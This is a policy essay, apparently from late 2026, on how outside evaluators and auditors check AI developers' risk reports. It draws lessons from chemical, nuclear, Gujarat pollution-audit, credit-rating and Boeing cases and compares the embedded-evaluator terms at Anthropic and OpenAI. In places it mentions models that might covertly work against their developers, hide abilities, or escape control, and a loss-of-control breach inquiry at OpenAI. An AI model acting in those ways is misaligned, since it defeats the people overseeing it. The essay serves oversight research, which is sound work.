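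Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it.

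Anthropic therefore accepted the practical consequence of METR's view without conceding that the August report had been wrong. METR's review may not have caused the change, because McCandlish had already promised an announcement and five days is a short time to change a securities filing in response to an outside review. Legal risk may also have played a part, since investors can sue over a misleading statement in such a filing, which gave the company's lawyers good reason to favour disclosure.

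### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Outside tests supported OpenAI's assessment of two of its models. After warning about Astra in August 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Britain's AISI published its own tests of the two models on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*.

AISI gave the models a well-secured simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's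 rating.

This is good evidence against the common suspicion that developers exaggerate how dangerous their models are because it makes them sound impressive. The rating is also somewhat more credible because it put a burden on OpenAI, which had to have safeguards ready earlier.

But a company that has already chosen the highest rating can't have rated its model too low, which is the error the public has most reason to fear. AISI also ran these tests with safeguards switched off, so the results support OpenAI's account of what the models can do but don't show whether its protections are good enough. A company under pressure to release a model has more reason to be optimistic about the protections.

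### A small sample of willing companies

Judging from these cases, Anthropic and OpenAI may usually be about right and sometimes a little too generous to themselves. But there are only a few cases, and they aren't a random sample, so the pattern may not hold for developers in general.

An outsider can make such a comparison only if the company agrees, and companies that expect an embarrassing result can refuse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside developers might act against them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. These four also got the best grades in the safety index that July. The companies that got an F were not in the pilot, so the sample probably makes the industry look more reliable than it is.

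The published reviews may also be only a selection of those written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It did not, and they changed none of their conclusions, but the public can't tell how often companies with a veto have used it. Their review also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers in that position can find bad arguments but are unlikely to find facts the company left out.

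The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because reviewers have limited time and tend to check the claims they doubt. Most of Anthropic's 186-page August report may be accurate but too routine for anyone to check.

These outside reviews are not routine either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to request one, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

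### Data that would settle the point

Tracking promises would require a public register listing each promise, its date, the evidence that would show the company had kept it, and any later changes. The register should distinguish promises that a company weakened shortly before they would have applied from those it revised when nothing was at stake. Existing scores miss this difference because they measure what companies can prove at one moment.

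An outside body could draw claims at random from every frontier developer's risk reports and check each one with full access to the company's records. Suppose it checked 40 claims and found 14 errors. If these were simply mistakes, about half should make the company look safer than it is. If 12 of the 14 did, luck would be a poor explanation, since chance alone would produce 12 or more less than 1% of the time.

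Even that result wouldn't prove that anyone had been dishonest. Tests for dangerous abilities tend to miss some of what a model can do, so an honest developer will underestimate danger more often than it overestimates it. To distinguish limited knowledge from selective reporting, the same body could compare what a company wrote internally with what it published. If both versions contain the same error, the company needs better tests, but those won't help if the internal version is right and the public one is more reassuring. METR made that comparison for the August report, and the two versions differed on the claim that determined whether extra safeguards were required.

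## What other industries show about self-regulation and paid auditors

Outsiders have checked only a handful of AI developers' risk reports so far. Older industries have relied on voluntary codes and paid auditors for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Their studies cover industrial air pollution, bonds and vehicle emissions, so they can't settle how AI companies will behave. But they show which arrangements have failed elsewhere and how badly.

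### A code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust chemical companies in general. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In October 1989 the main trade association responded by requiring all its members to adopt a code of conduct called Responsible Care.

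The code listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to work on reducing waste, for example, but each decided how much to cut and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had never expelled a member for neglecting the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

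King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more poisonous ones. Then they compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same industry.

The companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster.

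When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test provides little evidence about companies that were members throughout, because it relies on the few that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

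Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the code's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used facts such as whether a company had belonged to the association before the code existed. They estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than non-members' comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

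Members did seem to have fewer accidents, though. Across nearly 3,000 plants over the same years, the estimated reduction was 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. This is consistent with the pollution results, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary code may help companies avoid harm they would suffer themselves but do little about harm to everyone else, and AI developers have similarly uneven incentives.

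The association later added outside checks. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that introducing third-party certification in 2005 made no statistically detectable difference to how fast members' emissions fell relative to non-members'. One likely reason is that the certificates covered how a company manages its plants, and a company can have excellent procedures and still have high emissions. The White House accord of September 2026 could have the same problem, because it calls for auditors to assess a developer's controls but doesn't set how safe the models must be.

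The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that almost 1,200 of the association's facilities had third-party audits by 2024. Members had cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, according to the same report, while hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% as more facilities reported them. Without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of these changes is due to the programme. Lenox credited the industry's earlier progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

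### Why nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear utilities regulate themselves much more strictly. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An INPO inspection takes five to six weeks, two of them at the plant, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

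The classic account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews and credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of the improvement in safety after the Three Mile Island accident. The industry's record is good. American nuclear plants have had no major accident since. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that they also went from producing less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010.

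This is weaker evidence than the chemical studies, because every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Operators were also gaining experience, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. Output is a better measure of reliability than of safety, and major accidents are so rare that a few decades without one is weak evidence of safety.

If INPO did work, it had help that Responsible Care lacked:

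- **A regulator.** The NRC can close a plant. King and Lenox write that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's phrase for the NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".
- **Insurers.** Ellis, who then ran INPO, listed insurance rates among the things that hold members to account, along with numerical grades and pressure from other utilities. Camacho reports that insurers still consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.
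- **A shared fate.** "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", the head of Detroit Edison told other utility bosses after Three Mile Island. Electricity can come from other sources, so one bad accident could lead the public to give up nuclear power altogether.

Utilities also had little profit to gain from taking risks because, as Taylor and Wolak point out, government agencies regulated their revenues. Safe operation saves money too, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to INPO.

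AI developers resemble the nuclear industry in some ways. When World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO, 26 utilities ran American reactors. There are fewer AI developers than that, so each could watch the others closely. A disaster at one might bring restrictions on all. But Taylor and Wolak explain that banks never feared closure as the nuclear industry did, because people regard finance as essential to the economy. Politicians now talk about AI in the same way. AI developers also compete for the same customers with no cap on the winner's profits, so telling a rival about a mistake hurts them more than it hurt a utility serving its own region.

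Even the nuclear arrangement may not last. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. That could be a mistake if the culture is strong because of NRC oversight.

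### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from a study in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors in the study were private firms, and each plant chose and paid its own. The rules were strict on paper, since audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to audit.

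Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Everyone they spoke to beforehand thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

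The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits. A lottery put about half of them under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
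4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. The auditors at those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

| | Old system | New system |
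|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 in 100 | about 5 in 100 |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, about 44 of every 100 readings were actually over the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29 of those as within it. An auditor could pass a plant without attracting attention by inventing a reading just under the limit, which explains why suspiciously many readings fell between 75% and 100% of it. The new system cut false passes by about 80%.

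Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. The auditors could measure pollution properly, but under the old system doing so was not profitable.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small estimated effect on air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also made the average difference larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the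 effect shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did where those reports were likely to bring a severe penalty.

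The researchers changed four things together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that two years is too short to rule out that the colleges might eventually start to collude with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

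Gujarat's old audit system had certificates, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence, but auditors still hid about two thirds of the violations. Current proposals for auditing AI developers rely on similar safeguards, which failed in Gujarat when nobody re-checked the auditors' work and plants could hire a different auditor.

### When checkers compete

Competition between checkers can make this worse. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, grew rapidly from the late 1990s. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) compares industries by how much ground Fitch gained. Where Fitch gained most, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely matched to the interest rates investors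 demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default.

Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found that the effect was no longer significant after allowing for differences between industries. So the case against competition between rating agencies is plausible but unsettled.

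The evidence that payment matters is somewhat more direct. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) of companies that two agencies had rated, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass and gain almost nothing from a strict test, because other people breathe most of the fumes. The state restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract customers.

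This study shows only an association, and garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways. But with so many tests, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, and the loss of customers after a failed test is consistent with drivers shopping for leniency.

Gujarat's new system also fixed the price but had the opposite result, because plants could no longer choose their auditor. A fixed fee therefore offers little protection on its own. If AI developers can choose among licensed auditors, the evidence from garages suggests that some will compete on leniency, which was Scholl's objection.

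### When the regulator borrows the maker's staff

Public regulation can involve the same conflicts of interest. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification on its behalf. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 people had this role, and a few dozen FAA officials oversaw them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the employees doing this work reported to Boeing managers.

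The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing first meant it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but during development extended it to lower speeds and made it much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about these changes. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

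The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known of safety concerns that never reached the agency. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software.

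The Boeing case is only one example, and people study it because it went so badly. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became much safer, so delegation doesn't always fail. It seems most dangerous when a product has a new feature that the regulator doesn't understand well enough to ask about, which is the normal situation with frontier AI. An understaffed AI regulator would be tempted to let developers' safety teams run the tests and certify the results, and those teams would face the same pressure to meet a release date as Boeing's engineers did.

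After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on its behalf and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with them. A law that lets AI developers' staff certify models could include such protections from the start.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The incentives in these studies are common, so AI evaluators probably face them too. The effects may differ in size, because auditing a model differs in several ways from measuring a chimney's emissions.

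A Gujarat auditor who lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others. AI evaluators have only a few possible clients, so in that respect their conflict of interest should be worse. But in so small a field, everyone would soon hear about a dishonest evaluator. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors in a concentrated market to have better reasons to protect their reputation, though they add that even very concentrated markets in America have not kept reports reliable without oversight.

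The bigger obstacle is that AI has no agreed measurement to repeat. Two competent teams with the same equipment should find roughly the same amount of soot in a chimney, but teams testing the same AI model may disagree, as CAISI and AISI did over GPT-5.5. A lenient evaluator could therefore blame any disagreement on method. Gujarat's bonus for matching the re-check might even backfire by encouraging evaluators to run the standard tests and ignore unfamiliar weaknesses.

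Part of this problem can be solved, because if an evaluator reports a jailbreak, a second team can try it and see whether it works. But if the evaluator reports finding nothing dangerous, the second team can only search again, and may also miss whatever is there. This makes a finding of no danger the hardest to check, and it is also the result that a developer paying for an evaluation would most like to get.

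Catastrophic harm is also much rarer than pollution. The Gujarat researchers could measure whether honest audits made the water cleaner, but researchers studying AI evaluators, or a government judging IVOs, would have to rely on weaknesses and near misses.

Finally, AI models change quickly. In Gujarat the typical re-check took place 10 days after the audit, when the plant was still much the same. A re-check of an AI model two weeks later could give a different result simply because the model had changed. The MAX is a better comparison, because Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of it. Evaluators can re-check a frozen copy, but then someone must also confirm that customers get the version that passed.

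### A trial with AI evaluators

Researchers could run something like the Gujarat experiment on AI evaluators. They could randomise individual assessments rather than developers, because with three companies in each group, one unusual company could decide the result. Suppose five developers each release six important models a year, and evaluators examine every model for three dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and attempts to escape human control. That makes 90 assessments a year, and a lottery could put 45 in each group.

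In the first group, the developer would choose an evaluator, pay it and negotiate the terms. In the second, a lottery would pick the evaluator from an approved list, and a central fund would pay a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. The developer could correct factual errors but not veto the report. The same evaluators should work in both groups, so that differences in skill could not explain the results.

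A separate team would then re-check every assessment on a frozen copy of the model, with the same access and computing budget, and without knowing which group the assessment came from. Because there is no agreed measurement, the organisers could also plant faults in some copies, for example by switching off a filter or training the model to hide an ability. The evaluators would know that some copies had planted faults, but not which ones. The developer's commercial staff shouldn't know which ones either, because they might warn an evaluator they had hired. These copies would have to stay in a secure test environment.

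The main result would be the rate of false reassurance, or how often an evaluator reports no serious weakness when the re-check or the planted fault shows one. For example, an evaluator might report eight out of ten planted faults when the lottery assigns it, but five when the developer hires it. If the pattern held across many evaluators, dependence on the developer would be the obvious explanation.

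If AI evaluators behaved like Gujarat's auditors, with the rate of false reassurance falling from 29% to about 6%, the trial would need roughly 40 assessments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which could be done within a year. If the effect were half as large, the trial would need over 200 in each group and take more than four years, by which time the models and tests would have changed greatly. These figures assume that all assessments are independent. Assessments of the same developer will probably resemble each other, so the trial would need more of them.

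The trial might also understate the benefit of reform, because an evaluator assigned by lottery may still be lenient with a developer that could hire it later. The organisers could measure this effect by asking some evaluators to take only lottery work and comparing them with the rest.

The organisers should also measure whether developers fix what the evaluators find, perhaps by having a new team attack the safeguards three months later. For a fair test, the reports would have to go to somebody who can delay a release. Gujarat's plants mostly cleaned up where they expected severe penalties. If a bad report has no consequences for the developer, honest evaluation may look useless when the actual problem is a lack of enforcement.

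Getting developers to take part would be hard. Gujarat's regulator told the plants by letter that the rules had changed. Without a law, AI developers would have to volunteer, and those with the most to hide could refuse. Money is less of an obstacle, and Brundage and colleagues already want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for studies of how good audits are.

A cheaper first step would be to keep the present payment arrangements and re-check a random fifth of the assessments that developers already commission. This could not show whether a central fund works better, but it would measure how often the assessments give false reassurance, for comparison with Gujarat's 29 in 100. If that rate turned out to be very low, changing who pays would be much less urgent.

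## Whether outside evaluators can see enough and publish what they find

Assigning evaluators by lottery would need a law or unusually cooperative developers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began a less demanding arrangement called embedded evaluation, in which each company chooses outside evaluators to work inside it with access to internal systems and staff. No law required this, so the evaluators could rely only on the companies' public promises and their wish to look trustworthy. The terms they got are good evidence of how independent an evaluator can be without legal power.

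### The September promises

In his essay on slowing down, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reports.

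The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, then published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
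3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect a few interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

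More than 200 researchers had signed by October, including Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these conditions, but the conditions are fairly modest. A developer could still choose and pay its evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did under the system that produced so many false reports. The intellectual property exception is also broad, because much of what an evaluator learns about how a company trains its models is a trade secret.

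### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

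Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can redact information in a few defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but may also publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

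A trial period is reasonable, since Anthropic can't know at first whether a new evaluator will keep its secrets. But Anthropic also decides who gets more freedom afterward, so an evaluator that wants it has a reason to soften its first report.

Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

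Accenture is so large that the fee alone probably doesn't make it dependent. But it also works with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients, so a harsh report could put much more than the fee at risk. The Forum's first condition is meant to exclude this kind of tie. The Forum would presumably object less to a donor-funded nonprofit such as METR, though METR has ties of its own.

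### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also plans a separate assessment of the company's monitoring.
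- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than oversight. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

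Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can examine relevant code, training data and results, and query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. But their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

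The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

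Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers dismissed a warning about a model in March. The best evidence might be staff messages from that time, but none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that Apollo had been unable to confirm a claim, but they probably wouldn't learn what the claim was.

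Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

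### How the terms compare

| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR's donors; developers give it free use of their models | Anthropic | OpenAI generally offers to pay outside assessors; METR takes no payment |
| What the evaluator can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Less than METR | Material for agreed assessments, and some staff |
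| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions in defined categories | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators | The assessors, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Can the company end the access? | Yes | Yes | Yes; Apollo's pilot lasts four months |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised and to the Forum's condition on access. Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker terms. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI's agreements exist but also says they fall well short. He notes that OpenAI announced them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work.

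OpenAI's approach has some advantages. Four organisations with different skills are more likely than one to raise useful disagreements, and a team that studies one training run for months may find problems that a team examining the whole company would miss. METR can also set its own priorities within the run it is examining. But it cannot switch to a different run, and an evaluator with a fixed assignment would struggle to discover that the company has chosen the wrong thing to examine.

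### Arguments over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted more control over evaluators' reports than their September statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed by 8 October, a week before it announced METR's terms.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and redacted only confidential information.

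An evaluator who works at several developers could reveal one company's secrets to another, even by accident. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

To prevent leaks, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The ban would do little harm if it applied to individuals and not to whole organisations, because METR could still send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. Observers would do much more harm, because an employee with doubts about a release is unlikely to describe them while a colleague from another department takes notes.

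Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator might soften a report to preserve its relationship with the developer, even if the developer never vetoes anything.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

For its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR had what it called unprecedented access to internal data. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

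METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact material, and whether METR's own findings depended on that material. METR's report included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR concluded that the public had to trust its judgment far more than was ideal for such an important question.

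Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

This is a legitimate reason, because if AI is accelerating AI research, instructions for doing the same would be dangerous in the hands of a careless company. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which reason was behind any particular redaction. Someone who has seen the material and has no stake in Anthropic could. METR is one candidate, but its contract limited what it could say. A government office or a second evaluator could read the full report and state whether each redaction was necessary, much as the FRONTIER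 Act would let officials review redactions they thought excessive.

The missing evidence was probably important. METR wrote that its view of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, changed several times as it got more detailed information. Its researchers and Anthropic's were also unsure how to fit the evidence together. Since specialists with the data were this unsure, readers who see only the conclusion should be quite uncertain about it.

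McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in October, which allows redactions only in narrower categories. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence from METR's next report on a similar subject, the narrower categories will have made little practical difference.

### Early inquiries at OpenAI and three other developers

METR tried a less intrusive process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report.

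The process covered whole companies instead of single releases, so a company could not keep a dangerous model out of the assessment by not releasing it. METR also designed the process to repeat periodically, which would make changes easier to spot. But each company controlled whether its own secrets were disclosed, and METR had to rely on information the companies agreed to provide.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was a harder test, because OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to explain. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to examine its records. According to Reuters, the researchers had planned to spend two days at the company. The inquiry took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

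Encouragingly, OpenAI supplied the missing transcripts, and the researchers praised the access it eventually gave them. But they found the gaps because they knew enough to look for them. A less experienced team, or one that had kept to the original two days, might have written a confident report from incomplete records.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. They admitted that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

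The admission is to their credit, and it is the clearest evidence in these cases that evaluators can be under pressure even when nobody pays them. An evaluator funded by donations still needs the company to grant it access next time. A court doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, because it can order the company to hand over records. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. OpenAI can contest that allegation.

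### The three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

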